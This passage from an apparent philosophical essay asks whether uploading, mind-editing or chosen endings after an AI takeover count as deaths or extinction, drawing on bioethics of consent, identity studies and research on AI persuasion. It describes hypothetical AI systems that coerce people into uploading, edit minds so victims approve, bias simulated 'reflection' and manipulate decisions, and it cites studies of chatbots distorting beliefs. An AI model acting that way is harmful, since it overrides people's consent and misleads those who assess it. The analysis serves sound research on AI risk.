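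Nicholas Agar disagrees. According to the jacket of his book *Humanity's End*, the most dramatic ways of enhancing the intellect "could in fact kill us". He illustrates such transformations with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people, according to a review of his later book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The victims keep all their personal memories but now have the aliens' values. An account of identity based only on memory would count them as survivors, which few viewers would accept.

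John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, points out that Agar's objection to radical enhancement does not depend on one meaning of identity. It applies whether enhancement would literally end the person or would remove whatever made it worthwhile for them to continue. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar responds to the comparison with growing up by arguing that adults have an authority over their life plans that children lack. A child's plan to spend every day climbing trees has little claim on the adult she becomes, but a scientist's plan to finish her life's work may have a stronger claim on whoever she turns herself into.

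This weakens Bostrom's comparison but doesn't show that radical enhancement kills anyone. An adult's settled plans can include plans to change, and someone who abandons a settled plan after a religious conversion is still alive.

Schneider worries that people may choose enhancements without knowing what they themselves are. If an enhancement removed a property that was essential to someone, the result would be a different person, and knowingly choosing it would be "tantamount to suicide". Many supporters of enhancement think that people are patterns of information, but Schneider replies that they have not said how much a pattern can change before the person is gone. She thinks that, on their theory, erasing someone's childhood memories would clearly be too much and routine cell repair would be harmless. The cases in between include deleting the memory of a bad relationship, adding a chip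 to expand working memory, and giving someone echolocation like a bat's.

One solution she considers is to accept only changes that imitate the brain's natural development. But this would rule out much of what the supporters want, because they aim to go far beyond natural development. Her argument shows that a pattern theorist needs to explain the middle cases. It is weaker as evidence of death, because if Parfit is right, there may be no further fact in those cases about whether the person survives.

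DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, thinks much of the debate confuses numerical identity with narrative identity. *Numerical identity* is being the same individual over time. *Narrative identity* is a person's conception of themselves, including their central values, their roles and the story they tell about their life. A teenager in an identity crisis who asks "Who am I?" is asking about her narrative identity, not whether she is the same individual who existed last year.

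DeGrazia argues that enhancement changes only narrative identity. Someone whose intellect has been improved would remember life before the procedure and keep most of their intentions, so even psychological theories would count them as the same individual. On the biological view, which he favours, the same human organism is obviously still there. He then examines seven traits that people might consider untouchable: psychological style, personality, intelligence, the need for sleep, normal ageing, gender and membership of *Homo sapiens*. He points out, for example, that we usually applaud a cynical or painfully shy person who tries to change their personality.

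The distinction is useful for estimates because someone who says that an AI system's victims "are not the same people any more" may mean either that they are dead or that their lives have taken a terrible turn. But DeGrazia's reassurance relies on memories and intentions surviving, and he sets aside truly extreme changes of personality as unrealistic, although those are the changes that matter after an AI takeover.

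Very long lives raise the same problem, even without any enhancement of the mind. The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that living 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans could not stretch that far and the later person would not be the same person as the earlier one. Bostrom replies that someone could easily have a project that takes centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that technology might improve memory. He adds that if Glannon were right, it would be undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children don't plan decades ahead.

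Williams raised a different objection in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years, but she is bored and cold, and she refuses to take any more. Williams thought an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it was still oneself and the life fit the aims that made one want to go on. If her character stays fixed, she eventually runs out of things that can interest her, but if it changes enough to keep her interested, her later life may no longer fit the aims she started with.

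Bostrom agrees that a very long life would need continued mental growth to avoid repetition. He can also say that aims need not last a whole life. A student who wants to become a doctor may end up caring mostly about her garden and her grandchildren, but her early ambition was still a good reason to live through her twenties. Williams does show that someone could remain the same person throughout a life without getting what they wanted from it.

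### Which changes relatives treat as a loss

Philosophers since John Locke have often based identity on memory. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) investigated whether families see identity that way when a relative has a disease that damages the brain. They recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social behaviour, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58, the comparison group, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

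Participants rated how much the patient had changed on a list of traits. The researchers compared the 15 traits most tied to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, with the 15 least tied to it, such as curiosity, energy and humour. Participants also answered questions about symptoms and about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person.

| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
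|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Depth of the change (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life to a similar extent, so severity doesn't explain why families saw more loss of identity in frontotemporal dementia. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed all the changes together, moral change was by far the best predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived loss of identity, compared with 0.15 for difficulty with language. Memory loss, depression and changes in traits less related to morality had no measurable effect.

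The result for memory is less certain than it sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, about half the size of the effect of moral change. It wasn't statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a real effect. Relatives also didn't treat the patients as dead. People who say "he isn't the man I married" usually keep visiting him, and even for frontotemporal dementia, the average answer about the "same person underneath" was in the middle of the scale.

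Diseases like these mostly make people less kind and less honest, so the study can't easily separate change from decline. In an earlier study, described in the Effingham Herald's *Identity for many Alzheimer's patients can be found in moral traits*, Strohminger and Nichols asked people about imagined changes for better and for worse. Becoming more generous or empathetic, or more cruel or racist, mattered more to participants than becoming forgetful or taking up classical music.

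Whether the change is for better or worse also seems to matter. In 2015, Kevin Tobia gave participants a story based on Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose friends thought he was "no longer Gage" after an iron bar went through his brain. An accident made a kind man cruel in one version and a cruel man kind in the other. Participants were more inclined to think the original man was gone when he had become cruel.

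If these judgments determined who had died, an AI system that made everyone crueller would cause more deaths than one that made everyone kinder by the same amount. People with different ideas of kindness would also count different numbers of deaths. The experiments are better evidence of which changes people would mourn than of which changes a person survives.

### Fear, attachment and memory over 200 years

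The point at which changing a person amounts to ending them could depend on the size of the change, its speed, or whether it follows from the person's own reasons. An invented case shows how these criteria differ. Ruth is healthy and can edit her own mind, but she is too frightened of travelling to visit her daughter abroad. Over 60 years she removes her fears, one at a time. Once she no longer fears losing anyone, her attachments seem to bring her little except grief, so she spends the next 70 years weakening them. By then most of her memories are of people she doesn't care about, and over another 70 years she deletes all her memories from before the first edit.

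| Stage | Links to the original Ruth at the end | Speed | Ruth's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, years 1 to 60 | 85% | slow | she wants to visit her daughter |
| Attachment, years 61 to 130 | 45% | slow | attachment brings grief |
| Memory, years 131 to 200 | 5% | slow | the memories no longer interest her |

If we judge by the size of the change, the answer depends on the cut-off and on what we measure. Ruth dies while removing her attachments if the cut-off is 50%, and while deleting her memories if it is 10%. Her family would probably choose the earlier date, since loyalty and compassion are among the traits that mattered most to the relatives in Strohminger and Nichols's study. Locke's followers would choose the later one. She never dies if we compare each year only with the year before.

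Ruth clearly passes the test of speed, because she makes every change slowly. The test has some justification. Slow editing lets her get used to each change, form memories of it and reverse it if she dislikes the result, none of which she could do if she made all the edits in one night. But either way, she ends up with the same 5% of her original links, because slowness can protect the chain from one year to the next but not the direct links to the beginning. An AI system that secretly made the same edits to her over 200 years would also pass the test.

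Ruth's own reasons distinguish the stages better. The original Ruth wanted to lose her fear because she loved her daughter. Giving up that love defeats the purpose of the first edit, and she finds the second attractive only because the first has already changed her. All three stages pass if Ruth only needs a reason at the time, but if the original Ruth would have to recognise it as a good reason, the first passes and the other two probably fail.

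Under the stricter version, some ordinary changes would count as deaths. A young atheist may be unable to understand the reasons of the nun she later becomes, but she doesn't die when she converts. The looser version has a more basic problem. Acting for one's own reasons doesn't guarantee survival, since a man who drinks poison after careful thought still dies.

Of the three criteria, only size measures how much of Ruth is left, and it has no natural cutoff. Speed and reasons help decide whether her life developed through the changes or was interrupted by them. The overnight rewriting of a woman's values is large, sudden and unconnected to any reason of hers, so anyone who thinks changing a mind can end a person has good grounds to count it as a death, even if they can't decide about Ruth.

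## What does informed consent change?

The main objection to the consent rule is that consent seems to affect whether an ending is wrong, not whether it occurs. In 2024, 16,499 people in Canada died with medical assistance, about 5% of all deaths there, according to CKPGToday's *Most assisted deaths in Canada come after cancer diagnosis, annual report finds* (2025). They had asked for that help and the law allowed it, but they still died. Likewise, whether a destructive scan kills someone doesn't depend on whether they agreed to it.

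In Oregon, terminally ill patients can take a lethal dose of medication that a physician has prescribed. Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act Requirements* explains that this is not suicide, mercy killing or homicide under state law, but the death still requires a certificate. Oregon Health Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that physicians give the underlying disease as the cause and mark the manner of death "natural". The certificate mainly serves to certify the death for legal matters, such as settling the estate, and to document causes of death for public health statistics, and both purposes require counting patients who chose to die.

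Bioethicists mostly treat consent as a matter of permission. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can consent to acts that would otherwise violate their rights. For example, a patient's consent permits a surgeon to make a cut that would be an assault without it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses seven reasons for requiring consent, none of which concerns whether a patient has died. The reasons are that it protects patients' welfare, respects their autonomy, prevents abuse, maintains trust, recognises that people own themselves, keeps anyone from having arbitrary control over them, and protects their sense of personal integrity.

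Arbitrary control is a particular problem after an AI takeover. A patient who refuses surgery has courts and other doctors to back up the refusal. If an AI system held all power, it might respect every refusal, but no one could stop it from overriding refusals later.

### What to call a number that leaves out chosen endings

The best argument for the consent rule is based on what an estimate is for. Someone deciding how hard to work on preventing an AI takeover may want to know how much AI systems would do to people against their will. If a thousand people live happily for 200 years after a takeover and then choose to die, counting them among the people AI systems killed would make the takeover look worse than it was.

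Statisticians already separate deaths in this way. The crime classification of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) lists assisting suicide and intentional homicide as separate categories of acts leading to death. Even Rebecca Vachon, who criticises Canada's assisted dying programme in *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* (2026), accepts the complaint that its deaths are hardly comparable with American gun deaths.

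This is a good reason to report chosen deaths separately, but not to stop calling them deaths. Mixing them in with other deaths also causes problems. *ICD-Based Cause of Death Statistics Fail to Provide Reliable Data* argues that the World Health Organization needs a code for assisted dying in its classification of diseases, because current statistics don't fully capture why people choose it. Oregon instead identifies assisted deaths by matching the names on prescriptions with death certificates.

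A figure that leaves out chosen endings therefore needs a name other than "deaths". If the figure is based on actual consent, "people killed, uploaded or altered against their will" is clumsy but accurate. In the town of 1,000 people, it would include the 500 whom the AI systems killed and the 100 whom they uploaded by force. It would stay at 600 even if some of those 100 would accept their new lives on reflection, but the total under the consent rule would fall. That total would need a different name, such as "people who got an outcome they neither agreed to nor would accept".

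### An offer of uploading while the oceans boil

The consent rule also applies only if the consent is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines informed consent as consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. A longer list by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent*, has seven elements: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommendation, understanding, a decision and an authorisation. Some philosophers would also require the person to have an acceptable alternative, though others disagree.

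Redwood Research mentions an AI system that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but scans and uploads people's brains, especially if they would consent. Suppose this system tells a woman called Nadia that the Earth will be uninhabitable in a year and offers to upload her before then.

**Information.** Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient. The doctor must disclose what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this patient would find relevant given her values. No profession has conventions about uploading, so one of the other two standards would have to apply. Nadia would surely want to know that the scan destroys her brain, how long the AI system might store it, and whether anyone could copy or edit her. She would also need to know that philosophers disagree about whether she would survive. If she agrees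 because the AI system tells her that she will certainly wake up in a computer, she has not consented to the risk of dying.

The AI system would not need to know everything about uploading to ask for Nadia's consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists generally think patients can give informed consent to a treatment even when nobody yet knows its side effects because research is at an early stage. Similarly, the AI system could ask for Nadia's consent if it were honestly unsure whether uploads are conscious, but not if it had good reason to doubt that they are and didn't tell her.

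People who join medical trials often overestimate the benefits, partly because they think the trial is meant to help them when its aim is to produce knowledge. Nadia could easily make a similar mistake by thinking of the scan as a rescue when the AI system's main purpose is to clear the planet. Some philosophers think a clear explanation and a fair opportunity to understand it are enough for valid consent, even if the patient never understands it. On that view, billions of valid agreements would be easier to obtain, but many would come from people who had little idea what they were agreeing to.

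Under Oregon's assisted dying law, two physicians must judge whether the patient can make health care decisions, and must refer the patient for a psychological examination if either suspects that a disorder such as depression is impairing the patient's judgment. The patient normally makes a written request and two oral requests at least 15 days apart, and can withdraw at any time. Doing something comparable for everyone on Earth within a year would be a huge task, especially since much of the population would presumably be panicking. Young children and people with advanced dementia couldn't consent. A parent or another proxy might decide for them, but the consent rule, as stated, doesn't provide for this.

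**Voluntariness.** Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. Nadia should be able to go on living on a habitable Earth, but if she refuses, the AI system will leave her to die when it boils the oceans. That is very close to a mugger's offer of "your money or your life", even though the AI system may say that it isn't threatening her, since it will boil the oceans whatever she answers.

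**Acceptable alternatives.** A lack of good alternatives cannot by itself invalidate consent. A rich patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug can still validly consent to taking it. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors could rightly amputate the legs of patients who would otherwise have died, even if earlier American meddling in Haitian politics had contributed to the unsafe buildings. The philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer itself unfairly reduces the person's options.

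Their suggestion leads to different answers depending on who is ruining the Earth:

| What makes the Earth uninhabitable | What happens if Nadia refuses | Whether her informed "yes" is valid |
|---|---|---|
| an asteroid | she dies | yes |
| another AI system, which the one making the offer can't stop | she dies | yes, as consent to a rescue |
| the AI system making the offer | she dies | no |
| the AI system making the offer | she lives in a comfortable shelter | probably, as consent to uploading instead of the shelter |

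The Haitian example helps with the case of another AI system. The rescuer does nothing wrong by scanning Nadia, but she hasn't agreed to lose the Earth, and an estimate of the takeover's harm should still include what happened to her. In the last case, the shelter gives her a real choice about uploading but none about the oceans. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about trials that offer poor people a life-saving drug. Their decisions to take part are more voluntary if the researchers give them the drug either way.

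Even valid consent covers only what the person agreed to. Bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent, in which a patient lets the doctor do whatever seems best. Someone who told an AI system to improve her mind in any way it chose would be taking a greater risk, because one of the changes could remove her wish to withdraw consent.

### When nobody can ask the patient

Most versions of the consent rule also accept *hypothetical consent*, which is what a person would agree to if she could consider the question. David Enoch gives the standard medical example. An unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion, but they can't ask her, and it seems clear that they should go ahead.

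Doctors often justify this as *presumed consent*. Critics call the idea a fiction, since the patient hasn't consented to anything. A better interpretation is that she presumably would have consented if able to decide, because most people would and nothing suggests she is an exception. Doctors can no longer presume this if they know she is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions.

An AI system planning to upload humanity would rarely be in the position of doctors treating an unconscious patient in an emergency. Most people would be awake and able to answer, and if the AI system was causing the emergency, it could delay the upload. The comparison fits better for someone with a treatable brain injury who will die before anyone can wake her, if a scan is the only way to save anything of her.

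Medicine also gives actual refusals priority over hypothetical consent. The encyclopedia describes a competent patient who misunderstands a simple medical fact and so refuses a safe operation that would prevent a moderate disability, with no time to correct the mistake. He would presumably agree if he understood, but doctors still may not restrain him and operate, even if a reliable algorithm predicts that he would be glad afterwards. Under the consent rule, by contrast, Nadia would count as a survivor even if an AI system scanned her while she shouted "no", as long as she would accept the scan on reflection.

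Enoch distinguishes two concerns about autonomy, which helps to explain the difference. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over what happens to you, and *nonalienation* is living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. Forcing the scan on Nadia violates her sovereignty, even if life as an upload suits everything she cares about. Her hypothetical consent is evidence only that the outcome fits her commitments. Because the two parts of the consent rule measure different things, an estimate that uses the rule should count separately the people who actually agreed and those who would merely have accepted the outcome.

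### Who decides what counts as reflection

To find out what Nadia would accept on reflection, someone has to decide which facts she learns, in what order, how long she thinks, and whom she talks to. Those choices could determine the answer. She might refuse after ten years of discussion with her family and her priest, but accept after a month with a patient AI tutor that introduces her to happy uploads. Both processes could be honest attempts to work out what she would think with more knowledge, and no fact about Nadia determines which is right.

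If the AI system that is trying to upload her also runs the process, it can choose the version that ends in a "yes" without lying to her. It could run a thousand accurate simulations of her deliberating under different conditions and report the one most favourable to uploading.

An outside standard would make this harder. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, members of the public give their opinions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it together. The experiment, which covers six AI models and 12 policy topics, tests whether talking to a model changes people's attitudes in the same way as the polls did. A model that changed them differently would be a poor guide to what people think on reflection. But polls like these show how groups change their minds about public policy, so they couldn't show whether Nadia would accept being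 uploaded.

A judge of hypothetical consent should therefore at least be independent of anyone who wants the answer to be "yes", and should start from the values the person held before the procedure. Even then, two forecasters who expected the same events could give different death counts because one imagined Nadia reflecting for a month and the other for a decade.

### Choosing something nobody can imagine

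The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it radically changes what people know or who they are, especially their values and core preferences. Uploading might do both. More information about life without a body would help Nadia only a little, because she has never lived that way and can't be sure she would care about the same things after a century of it.

Some philosophers think consent to a transformative experience can still be valid if the person had a fair opportunity to decide and nobody deceived her. Others think it is valid if she knows how little she understands and prefers to go ahead anyway. For example, a dying woman could understand that uploading is a gamble and reasonably prefer it to certain death, even though she has no idea what being an upload is like.

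This works less well for a healthy person, who has much more to lose. A destructive scan also removes a protection that volunteers in medical research usually have, which is that they can leave a trial whenever they like. Nadia could later ask someone to delete her or give her a new body, but she couldn't get her old brain back. Gradual changes would be safer in this respect. The woman who removed her fears one at a time over 60 years could have stopped after the first, provided she still wanted to.

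An informed decision to stop living is different because no new experience follows it, so the person doesn't have to guess what being dead will feel like. But she can't know what she would be giving up, since another 500 years might include interests and friendships she can't yet imagine. She also can't say afterwards whether she chose well, so any judgment of her consent has to rest on what she knew and wanted beforehand.

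### Why a happy upload is weak evidence

Uploads and altered people, unlike the dead, could say afterwards whether they approve of the change. But the change itself may have caused their approval, in which case it is very weak evidence that nothing bad happened to them.

The effect on the evidence can be calculated. Someone begins by thinking it equally likely that a woman would or would not have accepted a forced change on reflection. If people approve afterwards in 95% of the acceptable cases and 20% of the unacceptable ones, then her approval raises the probability that she would have accepted it to:

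0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

If the AI system edits people's minds so that 90% approve even in the unacceptable cases, the result is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

In the second case, her delight is almost worthless as evidence. A faithful upload's approval is better evidence than an altered person's because the upload still has the original woman's values. It is decent evidence that the upload likes her new life, though not that the original woman survived. Even then, we would need to know whether the AI system had deleted the uploads who complained.

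Early evidence from ordinary chatbots supports this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs, lead them to adopt values that weren't theirs, or get them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were rated positively more often than average.

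They also found about 50 cases in which users seemed to have adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and then acted on them. Most of these users kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. In about 50 other cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

One likely explanation is that the people who sent the messages could still judge them by their own standards, while the people with false beliefs had lost part of what they needed to see the mistake. The evidence is limited, because Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and would have missed any later regret. Still, if people's approval is a poor guide after a chat, it should be a worse guide after an AI system has changed their brains.

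### How far AI systems can move a decision

An AI system that could talk people into uploading wouldn't need to edit their brains. Persuasion doesn't automatically spoil consent, since good doctors persuade patients all the time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. Of the two, only manipulation undermines consent.

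Current AI systems are persuasive once people discuss a subject with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than short written messages from the same models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots arguing about immigration shifted opinion by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate.

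Chatbots are much less persuasive when they have to hide what they are doing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert chatbots shifted votes by 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, while the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

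The hidden campaign failed partly because 40% of the people in it never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. An AI system that offered to upload people would raise the subject by making the offer, so the effect of the open conversation is more relevant. However, views on a basic income are probably easier to change than a wish to keep one's body.

Consenting is an action as well as an opinion, and AI systems can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After talking to an AI model for about seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause. For uploading, the equivalent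 group would be people who are tempted but undecided.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A mixture of every strategy, including appeals to emotion and anticipated regret, raised signing by 23.7 points. A high rate of agreement to uploading would therefore be poor evidence that people had understood the information.

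Results vary a good deal when money or health is involved. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to an AI model instructed to manipulate them, while others read one-sided information cards. Those who talked to the model were significantly more likely to switch to the side it promoted, whether the subject was public policy, investments or food supplements. They were also more likely to stake a bonus payment on their investment plan, but the model did not significantly affect whether people would pay for a trial of a supplement or see a health adviser. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study with 572 participants, found that neither AI nor human advice changed how much of a possible £97 prize people gave to charity.

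Looking for manipulative tactics might not reveal which decisions had been compromised. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs.

None of these experiments involved an irreversible choice. Most people would think much longer about letting a machine slice up their brain than about signing a petition, so a short conversation might have far less effect on that decision. But an AI system that had taken over could talk to Nadia every day for a year, choose what news she saw and control her food supply. We can't use these experiments to estimate what percentage of uploading decisions to exclude, but they are a good reason not to accept every "yes" at face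 value.

In the town of 1,000 people, 200 chose uploading with a good understanding of what it involved. If 50 of them had instead agreed because they were manipulated, and would reject uploading on reflection, the total under the consent rule would rise from 600 to 650, even though 200 people would still be recorded as having agreed.

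## Is it extinction if everyone chooses to stop?

Suppose every person alive makes an informed decision to stop living, and the ending is painless. Under the consent rule, none of these endings count as deaths, but no humans are left.

Descriptively, humanity is extinct if everyone chooses to stop. Consent doesn't change that, just as it doesn't change whether a person has died. Whether this is the outcome people mean when they warn of extinction is a separate, evaluative question. Greenblatt's definition conflates the two questions by saying that an informed decision to stop is not extinction. It would be clearer to say that humanity would be extinct, but that his 25% excludes extinction by informed choice.

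Other definitions don't exclude chosen endings. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining existential catastrophe as the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which would include a premature ending that everyone wanted. Her broader definitions use the value of humanity's future, which she measures by what would be lost in an immediate, painless extinction. She adds that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. Whether Greenblatt is right to exclude chosen endings depends on that dispute.

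### How humanity ends and what is missing afterwards

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the state that follows, just as we distinguish dying from being dead.

On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because the process harms people, for example by making them suffer or cutting their lives short against their will. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity is bad as well. Parfit held a further-loss view. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. On an equivalence view, the last 1% of deaths matter in the same way as any other 1%.

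The two families disagree sharply about one of Torres's cases, in which an AI system persuades everyone that having children is wrong and humanity dies out over 120 years. If the arguments were good and nobody was under pressure, equivalence theorists have no objection. But the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". *Pro-extinctionists* think that humanity's absence would be an improvement. Most of them, including the philosopher David Benatar, reject killing as a way to bring it about, so they would welcome only a chosen ending.

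Choosing to die is a harder case for equivalence views than choosing not to have children. Toby Handfield explains in *A good exit* that death harms people when it deprives them of a life that would have been good on balance. A healthy woman who chooses to die at 300 might have enjoyed the next century. Torres's account counts only involuntary early deaths, so it leaves out her loss.

### What the main views imply about a chosen ending

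Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She assesses these reasons using contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only the last two reasons count, because neither people who never exist nor a civilisation can reject a principle. On this view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely chose a painless ending and nobody was traumatised.

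Some philosophers reply that contractualism allows possible people to have a claim to exist. If they have one, the consent of everyone alive is not enough to justify extinction. But it is hard to limit such a claim to cases of extinction, since it would also seem to give possible people a complaint against every couple who stop at two children.

James Lenman doubts that the timing of extinction matters much. The stars will eventually go out, so some generation has to be the last. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman writes that from an impersonal standpoint it makes "no very obvious difference" when that happens. Someone who dies at 20 has died young, but Lenman sees no equivalent for a species, because whether today counts as humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long humanity lasts.

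This is awkward for any definition that refers to "premature" extinction. Greaves could answer that an extinction is premature if it cuts off a future worth having, but that assumes lost future lives count, which is part of the dispute. Handfield supports Lenman by imagining two histories with the same number of equally good lives, one crowded into a short period and the other spread over a much longer one. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. At most, this shows that length has no value of its own, because his comparison holds the number of lives fixed, whereas an ending next year would reduce it.

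Lenman accepts that the last generation would lose something. He compares its dismay with that of people who had planned to have children and discover that they can't. The comparison is much weaker for a generation that chose to be the last, because couples who decide against having children don't usually grieve as infertile couples do.

Samuel Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) gives a reason to think that even a willing last generation might be unhappy. He discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone can still expect a normal lifespan, but apathy and despair spread, and even music, food and sex lose their appeal. Scheffler finds the core of this plausible. Medical researchers work towards cures they won't live to see, but would have little reason to continue if nobody was going to live after them. He concludes that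 in some respects the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

If Scheffler is right, people could agree at 30 to be the last generation and find at 50 that their work no longer seems worth doing. He considers the objection that the despair in the novel comes from disappointed expectations, and replies that people who had always known they were the last would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. Neither group chose to be the last, though. People who thought humanity had finished what it set out to do might feel differently, and if everyone stopped soon after deciding, they wouldn't face long, empty decades. Scheffler admits that his predictions about how people would react are speculative.

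The loss he describes falls on living people, so they could perhaps agree to bear it. But in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler argues that the values and attachments people already have give them powerful reasons to care about their descendants, and that they are more invested in those descendants than they may realise. A generation that sees no reason to continue may have overlooked something it cares about.

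In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick holds that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. He contrasts this reason for ensuring humanity's survival with the aim of maximising the number of happy lives. On Frick's view, a chosen ending would still be a loss. Similarly, if all the owners of a Vermeer agree to burn it, they destroy something valuable even though they haven't wronged one another.

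In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects that values of this kind will conflict with the welfare of future people, and that views that rely on them can't plausibly resolve the conflict. For example, if the next generation would be miserable, humanity's final value would count in favour of having children and the children's welfare would count against it. People who chose to stop for that reason would face this conflict.

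Fanciullo prefers to rely on welfare alone, but that has difficulties too. Owen Clifton points out, in a paper summarised by Queen's University, that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. Adding up happiness therefore can't explain why losing the utopia would be terrible but losing the dystopia would not.

On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing across all lives ever lived. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity survived for another 10 million years, with a steady population and lifespans of 100 years, there could be 500 trillion future people. The eight billion people alive today equal 0.0016% of that number. If the future people would have had good lives, it makes very little difference on this view whether today's eight billion die violently or by choice, because nearly all the loss is the future lives that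 never happen.

On the total view, however, a decision to stop would make things better if the lives in every remaining future would be bad enough. Handfield thinks humanity will eventually face this situation if it survives for long enough. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun swells and engulfs it in about five billion years.

Most of these philosophers were not discussing an ending that everyone chooses, so the verdicts below are largely inferences from their views.

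| View | Main reason why extinction is bad | A painless ending that everyone freely chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Finneron-Burns | living people suffer, die or are traumatised | not wrong |
| Lenman | the last generation loses its projects and hopes | little or nothing bad, if that generation accepts the loss |
| Scheffler | people's projects depend on having successors | a loss for those who choose it, perhaps greater than they expect |
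| Frick | humanity has final value | a loss, whoever agrees to it |
| Total view | good future lives never happen | nearly as bad as violent extinction, if the future would have been good |

Greenblatt's exception suits readers who hold one of the first three views. Someone who holds the total view and uses his 25% estimate to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction leaves out an outcome they should consider almost as bad as those it counts. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even people who are sure humanity's survival is good have to decide how good it is, because that may determine how much weight to give extinction risk against other priorities.

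### Whose agreement would be needed

Agreement among everyone alive is much less likely than it may sound. Suppose each of eight billion people has only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, and they decide independently. About 8,000 people would refuse, and the probability that nobody does is:

(1 − 0.000001)^8,000,000,000 ≈ e^−8,000

The chance that eight billion people would all independently choose to stop is zero for all practical purposes. If they did all say yes, the best explanation would be that something had influenced all of them at once, perhaps a dying planet or an AI system that controlled what they knew. Unanimity is more believable in a small group. If 200 survivors each had an independent 1% chance of refusing, there would be about a 13% chance that they all agreed.

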